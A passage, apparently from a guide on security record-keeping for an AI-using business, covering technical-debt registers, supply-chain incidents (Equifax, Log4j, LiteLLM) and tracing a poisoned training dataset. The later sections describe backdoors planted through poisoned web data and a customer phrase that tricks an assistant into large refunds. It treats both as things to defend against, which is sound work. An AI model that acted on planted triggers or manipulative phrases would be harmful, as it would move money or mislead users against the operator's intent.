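
| Location | Owner | Reason | Exposure | Cost to fix | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool's account in the payment system | Payments team lead | Limited access would have delayed the launch | Strangers can reach the tool through the assistant, and it has full access to payments | 2 days | 1 June |
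| Test copy on the spare office server | Operations lead, for now | The developer changed projects | Has a working refund key and an old library | 2 hours | 15 May |
| Call to the outside model | Head of engineering | The general model name saves work at each upgrade | The supplier can change the model without notice | 1 day, plus tests at each upgrade | 1 June |
| Forwarding threshold | Data team lead | Nobody checked it after the weights changed | Sends out more personal data than necessary | Half a day | 22 May |
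| Old sentences in the system prompt | Support product manager | Quick fixes for a previous model | Removing the wrong one could weaken the refund limit | 3 days, mostly testing | 1 July |

The location should include the asset's inventory identifier and be precise enough for a stranger to find. The owner is whoever can approve the repair, even if someone else took the shortcut. The reason lets a later reader judge whether the shortcut still makes sense. For example, the reason for the refund tool's shortcut no longer applied once the tool launched.

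Exposure describes who can reach the weak point and what they could do from there, which the shop needs to know to decide what to fix first. The cost to fix is the principal, and a rough estimate is enough. Each entry also needs a review date, or it can be ignored for as long as the code comment was. On that date, the owner must either schedule the repair or record why the shop will keep the debt longer.

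When a code comment describes technical debt, it should include the debt's register number. A program can then list comments that have no register entry and entries whose comment has disappeared. Someone still has to check both lists by hand, because developers do not always delete a comment when they finish the work. In the sample that Bhatia and colleagues classified, about 3% of the comments described debt that developers had already fixed.

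## Deciding which technical debt is a security risk and dealing with it

The five entries in the shop's debt register would take about seven working days to clear, and a larger company's register might hold years of work. An organisation deciding what to fix first needs to know whether technical debt generally makes a system easier to attack, or only certain shortcuts do.

### Debt and vulnerabilities in Chromium

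Much of the evidence comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In *Can Knowledge of Technical Debt Help Identify Software Vulnerabilities?*, Nord, Ozkaya and colleagues (2016) asked whether knowing where a program has debt helps developers find vulnerabilities that are hard to spot by scanning the code alone.

They studied the version released in February 2012, which had 18,730 files, and found 79 issues that developers had labelled as security problems. For each one, they identified the files that the repair changed and judged from the discussion whether technical debt was involved. They also checked whether those files had design flaws that software can detect. One such flaw is a group of files with no visible connection that developers keep having to change together. Slides by Nord and colleagues give the results:

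| | Files with a design flaw | Files without one |
|---|---|---|
| Issue judged to involve debt | 15 | 6 |
| Issue judged not to involve debt | 50 | 8 |

About a quarter of the security issues (21 of 79) involved technical debt. The researchers did not classify ordinary bugs in the same way, so it is unclear whether this share is unusually high.

*Software Vulnerabilities, Defects, and Design Flaws* (Nord, Ozkaya and Shull, 2017) also reports a correlation of 0.988 between design flaws and security bugs, where 1 is a perfect match. The slides give 0.979. Values this high are rare for individual files, which suggests that the researchers compared averages for groups of files. The two measures also overlap, because the software finds some design flaws by looking for files that change often, and every security repair changes files.

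The developers' discussions are more informative than the correlation. When a large negative number crashed the browser, one developer wanted to find out where the number came from, warning that "if we patch it here, it will pop up somewhere else later". A quick patch at the point of the crash would have added debt, so a vulnerability can cause debt as well as result from it. As an example of debt leading to a vulnerability, Nord and colleagues explain that a team may repair a vulnerability in one piece of code and miss it in a duplicate elsewhere.

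*Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities? A Study of the Chromium Project* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) found only a weak link between bugs before a release and vulnerabilities after it. Code size and the number of features were more closely associated with vulnerabilities. The files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities for their size. A longer version of the study (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2016) found no strong link even for the most severe vulnerabilities. Bugs are not the same as technical debt, but a team that cleans up its buggiest files first may not be removing its worst security risks.

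### Weaknesses near developers' admissions

*WeakSATD* (Russo, Camilli and Mock, 2022) looked at code that Chromium's developers had themselves described as a shortcut. It searched 41,753 files for comments containing phrases typical of such admissions and found 847 blocks of code that these comments referred to. It checked the blocks against 34 rules based on the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of more than 900 types of weakness in software and hardware. Of the 847 blocks, 465 (55%) matched at least one rule.

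That figure is hard to interpret because the study does not report how many ordinary blocks matched the rules. The rules matched in 26% of all the files, but a percentage of files cannot be compared directly with a percentage of blocks. The most common match, in 197 blocks, was a rule about incorrectly marked blocks, such as an "if" statement without brackets. This can cause a serious error, but often it is only untidy. Russo and colleagues describe their study as preliminary and the weaknesses as potential.

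A match also doesn't mean the developer's shortcut was the weakness. In one example, a developer admitted in a comment that the code made an assumption about the size of a piece of data, but the rules flagged the code for three unrelated reasons, including a missing instruction to stop at the end of a step.

*What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues, 2024) searched 8,812 admissions of technical debt from open-source projects for 288 security terms, then reviewed the 546 results by reading them. Only 201, or 2.3% of all the admissions, pointed to a possible security flaw. These 201 covered 25 types of weakness, eight of which were on a 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous. About a third were too vague to match to any type.

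Of the 201 references, 123 were in issue reports and only 29 in code comments, so a search limited to comments would have missed most of them. The keyword search also produced many false alarms, because words such as "hack" often have nothing to do with security. The researchers did not check whether the code really had the weaknesses that developers described.

A follow-up, *Reading Between the Code Lines* (Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues, 2026), compared developers' comments with the results of code-scanning tools. Among 3,279 functions where developers had admitted technical debt in comments, it found 135 where the comments described a security problem. This was difficult to judge, and the two reviewers had an agreement score of 0.34 before discussing their disagreements, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

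Between them, three tools flagged 114 of the 135 functions whose developers had admitted a weakness in a comment. The rules in the 2022 study produced 113 of these results, while the popular scanner Semgrep found nothing with its default settings. But the tools usually flagged a function for a different reason from the one its developer gave. When the researchers compared the type of weakness in each comment with the types that the tools reported, only 6.42% of the pairs were closely related.

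In the other 21 cases, the only warning was in the comment. Some of these comments described race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Such faults are hard to find without running the program. A team that relies only on a scanner may therefore miss weaknesses that its developers have already written down. It would do better to show reviewers the comments and the scan results together.

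### Association, prediction and AI

All these results are associations, meaning that debt and weaknesses tend to occur in the same places. Large, complicated code is likely to contain more of both, so fixing the debt might not remove the weaknesses.

A much larger study, *On the capacity of Technical Debt to indicate security issues* by Apostolidis, Siavvas and colleagues, had the same limitation. It ran automated tools on 414 Java projects. Projects with more debt had lower security scores, but the correlation was only −0.277, so differences in debt account for about 8% (the correlation squared) of the variation in the projects' security rankings.

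The correlation was stronger for classes, the units into which Java code is divided. However, the researchers counted security warnings without adjusting for the length of each class, and their debt measure depends partly on length, so a long class could score high on both. Among classes with fewer than five warnings, the correlation was slightly negative. The warnings came from a scanner, so they are only possible vulnerabilities.

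*Predicting Vulnerable Code Changes Using Technical Debt Indicators* (Halepmollasi and Tosun, 2025) used signs of debt in six projects to predict which code changes were vulnerable, and found a significant association with real vulnerabilities. Reviewers can use such predictions to decide where to look first, even if debt did not cause the vulnerabilities. To find out whether reducing debt prevents vulnerabilities, researchers could reduce it in some randomly chosen components and compare how many vulnerabilities later appear in those components and in the rest, which none of these studies did.

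None of them measured debt in prompts, datasets or model weights either. They covered a browser and other open-source software, so applying their results to the shop's assistant takes some guesswork. The review by Tukur and colleagues does concern AI, and links the debts in its list to 12 security concerns. Five of them could arise at the shop:

| Security concern | Linked debts | Example at the shop |
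|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Undeclared consumers, configuration debt, glue code | Marketing reads the assistant's logs without asking |
| Data integrity | Unstable data, feedback loops, models that correct other models | The next model learns from the current one's mistakes |
| Security updates | Unneeded or scattered libraries, incompatible versions | An unused library misses a security fix |
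| Fail-safe mechanisms | Prototype code, weak boundaries between components | Old code for instant refunds skips the usual checks |
| Real-time monitoring | Feedback loops, prototype code | Nobody watches the old refund code for misuse |

The other seven concerns are privacy, resistance to manipulated inputs, transparency, access control, complexity, vulnerable dependencies and ethics. Tukur and colleagues based these links on earlier literature and their own reasoning, and did not count how often any debt led to an attack. Some links are plausible but loose, such as the one between relying on familiar algorithms and vulnerability to manipulated inputs. Reviewers can use the mapping to think of questions to ask, but not to decide which debt to fix first.

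### Do written admissions help attackers?

Anyone can read the comments in a public project, including attackers. In their 2024 study, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also surveyed 222 people with open-source experience about references to security problems in comments, issue reports and similar places. Half thought these references could create risks, and about 90% had written some themselves.

When the researchers asked what the risks might be, 131 answers mentioned exposing vulnerabilities, and one person described the comments as a "roadmap" for attackers. Another 38 said that inaccurate comments could mislead colleagues, and 21 that developers could reveal passwords or keys. But people also had good reasons for writing the comments, and the one they most often added to the researchers' list was to help others find and fix weak code.

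One reply to the concern is that an undocumented weakness still exists and is hidden mainly from the people who could fix it. If the refund tool's developer had written nothing, the tool would have had the same access to payments, and the next developer would have been less likely to notice.

The 2026 study only partly supports another reply, that attackers don't need comments because they can scan public code themselves. Free tools flagged most of the functions, but usually for a different reason from the one in the comment, so an attacker can learn something from a comment that a scan would not reveal. On the other hand, about a quarter of the 72 practitioners surveyed for the study tended to disagree that such comments helped them understand how someone might attack. Neither study looked for attacks that started with a comment, so the size of the risk is unknown.

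An organisation can get most of the benefit without publishing the details. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend giving developers ways to report weaknesses only to people they trust, and extending tools that search code for leaked passwords to catch these admissions too. The shop's comment could be "see debt entry 1 before changing this", with the explanation in a register that only certain staff can read. For a public project, it is safer to report an exploitable weakness privately to the maintainers and describe it openly after the fix.

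Deleting a comment that has already gone public does little to hide it, because version control keeps the old text. If the comment contained a key, the team has to replace the key. If it described a weakness, the team should give the repair a higher priority.

### Ranking debts by expected cost

One way to rank debts is to estimate how much each would cost over the next year and divide that by the cost of fixing it:

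(yearly upkeep + chance of an incident × loss) / cost to fix

All the amounts are in staff-days, and the chance is for one year. A score of 3 means that each day spent on the repair would save about three days in the first year. Suppose a company larger than the shop has three entries in its register, with these invented estimates:

| Debt | Yearly upkeep | Chance of an incident | Loss | Cost to fix | Score |
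|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned outside model | 1 | 4% | 200 | 3 | (1 + 8) / 3 = 3.0 |
| Abandoned server | 12 | 10% | 300 | 10 | (12 + 30) / 10 = 4.2 |
| Duplicated code | 10 | 0% | 0 | 15 | 10 / 15 = 0.67 |

The server comes first, then the model, then the duplicated code. However, the company has no good way to know that the chance for the server is 10% and not 1%. If both chances are really a tenth of the estimates, the scores are:

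| Debt | Score with the original chances | Score with a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned outside model | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Abandoned server | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Duplicated code | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The duplicated code now ranks above the unpinned model, although nothing about either has changed except a guess.

It helps to work out how wrong a guess has to be before the order changes. The unpinned model ranks above the duplicated code as long as its yearly chance of an incident is more than 0.5%. The company may be confident of that even if it can't choose between 2% and 4%. If the model's chance is 4%, the server ranks above it as long as the server's own chance is at least 6%. The company should therefore spend its time discussing the server's chance, because a small error there could change which job comes first.

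Some debts are worth fixing regardless of the chance of an attack. The refund tool needs six days of upkeep a year and would take two days to repair, so its score is 3 before counting the risk of theft.

The formula has other weaknesses. It treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 days the same as a certain loss of ten, although the first might close a small company. It counts harm to customers only if somebody converts it into staff-days. It also treats each debt separately, but attackers can combine them. An old sentence in the shop's prompt is much more dangerous when the refund tool can pay out any amount, so fixing the tool also reduces the risk from the prompt.

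An alternative is to score the type of weakness. *A Position Study to Investigate Technical Debt Associated with Security Weaknesses* (Izurieta, Kimball and colleagues, 2018) proposes ranking debts with a public scoring system for the weaknesses in the CWE catalogue. This makes scores easier to compare between teams, but the method suits coding errors better than an abandoned server, whose danger depends on what it can connect to.

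An organisation should deal at once with any technical debt that lets strangers move money or read personal data, and can rank the rest later by whatever method it uses.

### Fixing, isolating or accepting a debt

An organisation can fix a debt, isolate it, accept it for a limited time, or retire the asset that contains it. The shop might respond to its five entries like this:

| Debt | Response | Action |
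|---|---|---|
| Refund tool's full access to payments | Isolate today, fix this week | Put a payment limit in front of the tool, then restrict its account to refunds |
| Test copy on the spare server | Retire | Cancel its refund key immediately |
| General name for the outside model | Fix | Request a dated version |
| Forwarding threshold | Fix | Test the threshold with the current weights |
| Old sentences in the system prompt | Accept until 1 July | Leave them in place until the team has time to test their removal |

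A fix should remove the cause of the fault. If the assistant approves a large refund when a customer types a certain phrase, enforcing the limit in the refund tool protects the shop whatever the customer types. If the shop only blocked that phrase, another would probably work. After the repair, someone should try the action that used to work, such as using the tool's account to pay a supplier, and confirm that the payment system refuses it. They should also check the test copy and any other duplicates for the same fault.

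Isolation limits what an attacker can reach while the weakness remains. The shop could put a small program between the assistant and the refund tool to reject any refund above 100 euros. The program should also limit the daily total, or an attacker could request 99 euros a thousand times. Isolation may be the only option when the flaw is in a model's weights, because nobody can edit out one behaviour with confidence. In that case, the shop can take away the model's tools, filter its messages or restrict it to drafting answers for a person to send.

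Isolation is easy to undo by accident, because somebody who doesn't know why the small program exists may remove it to make refunds faster. The program needs its own inventory entry, and the debt should stay in the register until the shop fixes the cause.

Accepting a risk means deciding to leave the debt alone for now. The person who approves this should be responsible for the possible loss, so it should not be the developer who wants to meet a deadline. For the old prompt sentences, the head of support might record:

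- **Risk:** one of the sentences may confuse the current model and lead to a wrong answer
- **Reason for waiting:** removing the wrong sentence could weaken the refund limit, and testing takes three days
- **Temporary protection:** the payment limit in front of the refund tool
- **Expires:** 1 July
- **Review sooner if:** the model changes, the payment limit fails or a customer gets a wrong refund

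The expiry date must have a consequence, because people ignore reminders. Ideally, the shortcut stops working by itself. When the refund developer asked for full access to payments, the payment system could have granted it for seven days, after which the developer would have had to arrange narrower access or ask for more time. The expiry should fall on a working day, with a warning a week before, so that refunds don't stop on a Saturday night.

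Where a shortcut cannot expire automatically, the release software can block the next release until someone renews the acceptance or closes the entry. It should still allow urgent security fixes. Each renewal should require approval from someone more senior, so that the same manager cannot keep extending a one-month exception for three years. If nobody intends to fix the debt, the record should show this, and the temporary protection should become a permanent part of the system.

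### Decommissioning a model

Retiring a system removes its debt completely, provided that nothing stays behind. Suppose the shop trains a new model in the autumn and wants to decommission version 3 of its fine-tuned weights. It could:

1. **Find the dependents.** The inventory lists the systems that use the model. The model's access logs may show others that nobody declared, and the shop should also ask who uses its output. If doubts remain, the shop can switch the model off for an hour on a weekday morning and see what breaks.
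2. **Move the dependents.** Each owner needs a replacement, a deadline and time to test. Marketing's vouchers, for example, depend on the topic labels that the old model writes.
3. **Decide what to keep.** If a later model learned from this one's answers, an investigator may need the old weights and training data. The shop should archive them where no live system can load them, and set a date for deleting them.
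4. **Cancel keys and permissions.** If the old model shares a key with another system, the shop has to give that system a new key first. It should also remove accounts, network access and scheduled tasks that exist only for the old model.
5. **Stop and delete the copies.** These include test servers, quantized versions, automatic backups and files on developers' laptops.
6. **Delete the remaining data.** Conversation logs, search indexes and temporary files may contain customers' details. The weights may also reproduce parts of the conversations used in training, so any archived copy needs the same protection as the conversations.
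7. **Check that it is gone.** Someone should try the old keys and addresses, compare the hashes of stored files with those of the old weights, and watch for a month for programs that still request the model.

The third and sixth steps can conflict. An investigator may want the old support conversations, but privacy rules or the shop's promises to customers may require deleting them. If the shop has to delete them, it should still keep the dataset's hash, source and dates in case of a later warning.

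Publishing a model makes it much harder to retire. If the shop had put version 3 on a public hub, it could remove the page but not the copies people had already downloaded. It should keep the publisher account so that nobody else can claim the name. For the same reason, it should keep control of any web address that other programs use to reach the old model. Requests to that address should return a clear error message.

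The shop should handle the forgotten test copy's steps in a different sequence. The copy has no legitimate users, so the shop should cancel its refund key before looking for anything that depends on it. Because an intruder may already have found the server, the operations team should disconnect it from the network, save a copy of its disk, and compare every refund made with its key against real customer orders before wiping it. If any refunds have no matching order, the shop should also investigate the theft.

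## Using the records when a component or dataset is reported unsafe

A security notice usually gives a component's name, the affected versions and perhaps a fix. An organization that uses the component then has to work out which machines to switch off and whom to call. How long that takes depends mostly on the records it already has.

### The response, step by step

| Step | Records it needs | What happens without them |
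|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the notice to component lists | Bills of materials for software and models, datasheets for data | Staff search code and servers by hand, and finding nothing proves little |
| 2. Locate running copies | Inventory of servers and deployments, build logs | Staff fix the live assistant and leave a test copy running |
| 3. Find the owners | Current owner, deputy and contact details | The notice goes to people who cannot act on it |
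| 4. Judge exposure | Permissions, dependencies, debt register, access logs | Every copy looks equally urgent |
| 5. Isolate | Keys, permissions and dependent systems | A stolen key keeps working, or a shutdown breaks a system nobody thought of |
| 6. Replace or restore | Release records, hashes, known good backups | Staff may restore a version with the same fault |
| 7. Tell those downstream | Who uses the system, its outputs or copies of it | Other people keep using the faulty version |
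| 8. Correct the records | Notes from the earlier steps | The next response starts from the same wrong list |

Suppose the notice is about the shop's payment library. The bill of materials for release 12 lists a faulty version, but staff should also search the records of older releases, because one of them may still be running. If the notice is about a dataset or a website, a scanner has no package name to match, so staff have to search the datasheets by source and date. When a search finds nothing, they should note which records they checked so that no one repeats the work.

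Some affected machines no longer exist. Release software often creates a temporary server, installs everything on it, runs the tests and deletes the server ten minutes later. If one of the installed packages was malicious, it could have stolen the server's keys before then. The inventory will not list that server, but the build log should show what it installed.

To judge its exposure, an organization has to find out whether an attacker could reach the faulty component and whether one already has. Records of permissions and dependencies help with the first question, and access logs help with the second.

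The shop can vary the order of the steps. The refund tool can pay strangers, so the shop should switch it off as soon as someone confirms the match, and read the logs afterwards. If the affected component is a library in an internal reporting tool, the shop can judge exposure first and avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

The people downstream include the marketing team, whose vouchers depend on the assistant's logs, and any company that received a copy of the model. They need to know which versions and dates are affected, how to check their own systems and what to do next.

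Correcting the records is easy to skip because the emergency is over by then. CISA advises whoever wrote an SBOM to issue a revised one after discovering an error or new details about a component. If the response found an unlisted copy of the component or dataset, the organization should also find out why its earlier searches missed it.

### Equifax: a notice that missed the right people

In 2017, attackers stole personal data on at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, a large American credit reporting company. Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructs the breach in *Data Protection* (2018). GAO relied mostly on documents and statements from Equifax and did not test the company's security itself.

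| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | A US government team warns of a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building web applications |
| 10 March | Outsiders scan Equifax's systems, find the flaw in a website for disputing credit reports, and get in |
| About a week after the warning | Equifax scans its own network and misses the flaw on that website |
| 13 May | Attackers begin taking data |
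| 29 July | Equifax discovers the intrusion |

Equifax sent the warning to its system administrators, but the list of recipients was out of date, so the people responsible for installing the fix never received it.

Better records could have helped Equifax. A current list of owners would have directed the notice to someone who could fix the website. A list of the website's components would have contradicted the scan, giving staff a reason to look again. Equifax would then have had about two months to install the fix before the theft began. But outsiders ran commands on the server two days after the warning, so staff would also have had to check for intruders.

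An inventory of digital certificates and their expiry dates might have shortened the theft at Equifax by prompting someone to replace a certificate on time. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack, but it could not read encrypted traffic because the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. When an administrator replaced the certificate on 29 July, signs of the attack appeared.

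An inventory could have shown the weaknesses that let the damage spread, but Equifax would still have had to fix them. The website needed three databases, but the attackers found unencrypted passwords that let them into 48 others. Equifax had not isolated its databases from one another or limited how many queries a user could run, and the attackers ran about 9,000.

The attackers had left the logs intact, so Equifax could rerun their queries and work out what they had taken. It first estimated that the breach affected 143 million Americans. It added 2.5 million after finding that it had wrongly recorded one query as returning nothing, and another 2.4 million in March 2018 from a data table it had overlooked. A better data inventory might have led investigators to that table sooner.

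The shop keeps its conversation logs for 90 days. Equifax discovered its breach 141 days after outsiders first got in. If the shop took that long, it would already have deleted its logs of the first intrusion. It should keep access logs for longer, even if it deletes the conversations to protect customers' privacy.

### Log4j: finding a component inside other products

In December 2021, a serious flaw became public in Log4j, an open-source library that programs use to record events. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study major incidents, took Log4j as its first case and noted that developers had built the library into millions of systems. Many organisations did not know that products they had bought contained it.

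Nobody had a complete list of who used Log4j or which products contained it, according to MeriTalk's report on the Board's findings. The library's maintainers therefore could not notify everyone affected, and each organisation had to search its own systems. Even sophisticated security teams struggled to find the vulnerable code, according to Federal News Network, and the response delayed other important work for weeks or months.

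One federal department told the Board it spent 33,000 hours on its response. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 18 people working full time for a year. The figure covers the whole response, so it does not show how many hours a good component list would have saved.

The Board found that organisations using SBOMs did not have a significant advantage in responding, according to Tidelift, a company that sells services for open-source software. The organisations that responded best already had the staff, tools and processes to identify vulnerable assets, assess the risk and act on it.

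The finding reflects SBOMs as they were in 2021, when they could leave out a library inside another library. Complete lists would probably have shortened the search if suppliers had produced them and customers could link them to running systems, but they would not have made suppliers release fixes faster. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Review* still recommended exploring a baseline transparency requirement for companies that sell software to the federal government.

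Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers exploited Log4j less than experts had expected, but that the Board called it an "endemic vulnerability" likely to persist for years or decades. An organisation that cleaned its systems in 2022 could bring the flaw back by restoring an old backup or installing an old product, so it needs to keep checking.

### LiteLLM: a malicious update to an AI library

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use language models from many suppliers. The shop could use it to send difficult questions to its outside model. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, a collection of Python packages. These versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to the attackers.

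According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers had used a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their release process, to obtain a key for publishing packages. Security tools therefore belong in an inventory too, especially if they run on machines that hold publishing keys.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* gives a victim's account. A code editor used by an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI company, installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 six minutes after the upload. A bug made the malware start copies of itself endlessly, and the laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running. The engineer restarted it and investigated with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, which at first attributed the freeze to a runaway process of its own. They identified the malware at 11:40 UTC and reported it to PyPI at 11:58.

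FutureSearch's main project was safe because it required an older version of LiteLLM, but the malicious version came in through an old plugin that the editor started automatically. Anyone who had checked only the main project's component list would have wrongly concluded that the laptop was safe. After the engineer had deleted the malicious files, reopening the editor triggered the package again. An inventory that included editor plugins would have helped the engineer find the source, and retiring the old plugin earlier would have prevented the malicious version from coming in through it.

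FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the damage to the company as minimal. It warns other victims to clear their package installer's cache, because the installer may otherwise reinstall the malicious version from a saved copy.

### When did the exposure end?

A company that used LiteLLM had to decide which hours of its build logs to search, and the published accounts disagree:

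| Source | Time the malicious versions were available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The first figure comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and the second from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI removed the packages itself. FutureSearch's two accounts also conflict with each other. In one, PyPI blocked both versions at 11:25, but in the other the engineer downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI at about 11:58.

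If PyPI counted the exposure from the first upload, at 10:39, it ended at about 13:11. LiteLLM's notice includes a script for searching build logs, but the script stops at 12:44 by default, so a company that ran it unchanged could have missed nearly half an hour of installations. The notice also advises anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 to check. In the first days after an incident, searching a period several hours longer than the notice gives is safer, because the times first reported are often wrong.

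### What records changed for LiteLLM's users

Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. During the attack, they downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute, which is 46% of the usual rate. PyPI therefore estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

Many people could have installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM through another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that listed LiteLLM as a dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. This count does not include packages that depend on those packages.

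A lock file would have protected most of these users. It lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, and the installer follows it. Few records block an attack by themselves, but a lock file does, as long as nobody regenerates it during the attack. PyPI warns that a list of names and versions without hashes is not enough. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its developers had fixed the versions of its dependencies.

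PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have been enough here and for Telnyx, another package in the same campaign, which was available for 3 hours 42 minutes. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so those need an exception.

Exact version records also helped teams judge their exposure. Version 1.82.8 ran its malware during installation, while 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. According to FutureSearch, a developer who had installed 1.82.7 but never loaded the proxy server was not affected. LiteLLM still told everyone who had installed either version to replace every key on the machine, which is sensible unless a team can prove what its programs loaded.

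Replacing the keys requires a list of them. If the shop had installed the malicious version on its live server, its inventory would point staff to the outside model's API key and the refund tool's account, and they could replace both within an hour. Without an inventory, they would have to search the server for keys and might miss one that the malware had found.

Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was among the victims. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. An extortion gang claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but it was unclear how the gang got in. Good records might have helped Mercor replace its keys sooner and work out which customers to warn, but they could not have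 recovered any data already taken.

### Tracing a poisoned dataset

A warning about training data may name only a website. Suppose another company trains a model on repair advice from the web, and researchers report that one of its sources, a repair forum's domain, changed hands on 3 March. The new owner has been planting malicious text. The company has released three versions of its model and would trace the data like this:

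1. **Find the records from the domain.** The datasheets list the web address of each record, and 4,100 records come from this domain.
2. **Split them by collection date.** The company collected 3,840 before 3 March and 260 afterwards.
3. **Find the models.** Training logs show that version 1 used only the older records, while versions 2 and 3 also used the 260 newer ones.
4. **Find everything derived from those models.** This includes quantized copies and any model trained on their answers.

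The dates make a large difference:

| | With collection dates | Without collection dates |
|---|---|---|
| Records under suspicion | 260 | 4,100 |
| Model versions under suspicion | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Time to read the records, at two minutes each | About 9 hours | About 137 hours |
| Version to fall back on | Version 1 | None |

If the company had also failed to record web addresses, it could not identify even the 4,100 records. It would then have to suspect its whole dataset or ignore the warning.

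The trace identifies suspect records and versions but doesn't confirm which are poisoned. The new owner may have changed only some of the pages. A reader may also miss a poisoned record, because an attacker can hide a trigger in ordinary-looking advice. The small number of suspect records could still be enough to do harm, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in their experiments.

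The sale date might also be the wrong dividing line. If an intruder had been editing the forum since January, some of the older records could be poisoned too. The company should keep its copies of all 4,100 records so it can repeat the trace if researchers revise the date.

### Why deleting the records does not repair the model

Training on a record changes a model's weights. The trained model uses those weights without looking up the record, so deleting the record later does not undo the changes.

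It is also not possible to simply subtract the change that a bad record made. Imagine a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. Each training example has a target value, and training moves the weight halfway towards it:

new weight = old weight + ½ × (target − old weight)

A poisoned example has a target of 8, and two clean examples that follow have a target of 2:

| | Start | After the poisoned example | After the first clean example | After the second clean example |
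|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the poisoned example | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Without it | 0 | – | 1 | 1.5 |

The poisoned example raised the weight by 4. Subtracting 4 at the end would give 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, but the correct weight is 1.5. The subtraction fails because each later change depended on the weight at the time. In a real model, this dependence occurs across billions of weights and many thousands of steps.

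In this small model, clean examples gradually reduce the effect of the poison. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor in a language model can be more persistent. This is probably because clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

The company therefore has to return to weights trained without the 260 records. It can restore version 1, or retrain from a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) from before those records first appeared. If it has no such checkpoint, it has to retrain from the base model. Until the replacement is ready, it should withdraw versions 2 and 3 or remove their access to tools.

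The company should still move the records out of its dataset before it trains again, and keep them for investigators who want to examine what the attacker wrote.

### When there is nothing to match

All of these steps start with a notice. FutureSearch's engineer installed the malicious package an hour before PyPI received its first report, so no scanner could have matched it to a published warning. Someone noticed the malware only because a bug in it froze the laptop. The public advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), later identified LiteLLM by its package URL, so scanners could match it automatically. Companies that had kept their build logs and lock files could then check whether they had ever installed the malicious versions.

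A similar problem arises when a supplier doesn't disclose what a component contains. The developer of the shop's base model publishes no list of its training data, so the shop could not tell whether a warning about a poisoned website applied to the model. It could ask the developer, and CISA says that anyone who withholds security information from an SBOM should have a process for answering such questions. With ordinary software, the shop could analyse the finished program to find unlisted components, but it has no comparably reliable way to find out what data a model was trained on. If the developer did not answer, the shop would have to assume that the model might be affected and restrict what the model can do.

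Some attacks are also too fast for people to stop. Equifax had two days between the warning and the first intrusion, and FutureSearch had six minutes between the upload and the infection. An attacker may have copied every key on a server before anyone finds an owner's phone number. The shop needs protections that work before anyone reads a notice, such as lock files, cooldowns and a payment limit on the refund tool. Afterwards, it also needs its list of keys so it can cancel the stolen ones, because removing a malicious package does not cancel them.

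## Checking that the records are accurate and reduce risk

The shop can cancel every stolen key only if its list of keys is complete. The people who maintain the list can't easily tell whether it is complete, because they would have added any key they knew was missing. Someone else has to check, such as an outside auditor or a colleague from another team.

### Checking in both directions

An auditor first picks running systems and looks for each one in the inventory. This finds omissions, such as the test copy on the spare server. The auditor then picks entries from the inventory and compares them with the actual assets. This finds machines that no longer exist and entries with the wrong owner, version or permissions. Both checks are needed because an inventory can omit systems even if all its entries are accurate.

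The first check needs a list of running systems from a source other than the inventory, such as the cloud provider's bill or the payment system's list of accepted keys. If the auditor uses the same discovery tool that fills the inventory, anything the tool misses will be absent from both lists, and the inventory will look complete.

Other records need checking in both directions too:

| Record | From the system to the record | From the record to the system |
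|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Pick a server from the cloud bill and look for its entry | Pick an entry and confirm that the asset runs where the entry says |
| Datasheet | Pick a file from the training folder and look for its source and date | Pick a listed file and recompute its hash |
| Prompt log | Compare the prompt in use with the latest log entry | Pick an old entry and ask the named approver about the change |
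| Debt register | Pick a tool with excessive permissions and look for its entry | Pick a closed entry and try the action that the repair should prevent |

The auditor should write down what counts as an error before starting. Otherwise the audited team may argue about each finding.

### How many services to check

Suppose a company runs 1,200 services and an auditor picks 60 at random. If a share *p* of all services is missing from the inventory, the chance that all 60 are in it is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. If 5% were missing, that chance would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so a clean result would be unlikely. Setting the chance at exactly 5% gives:

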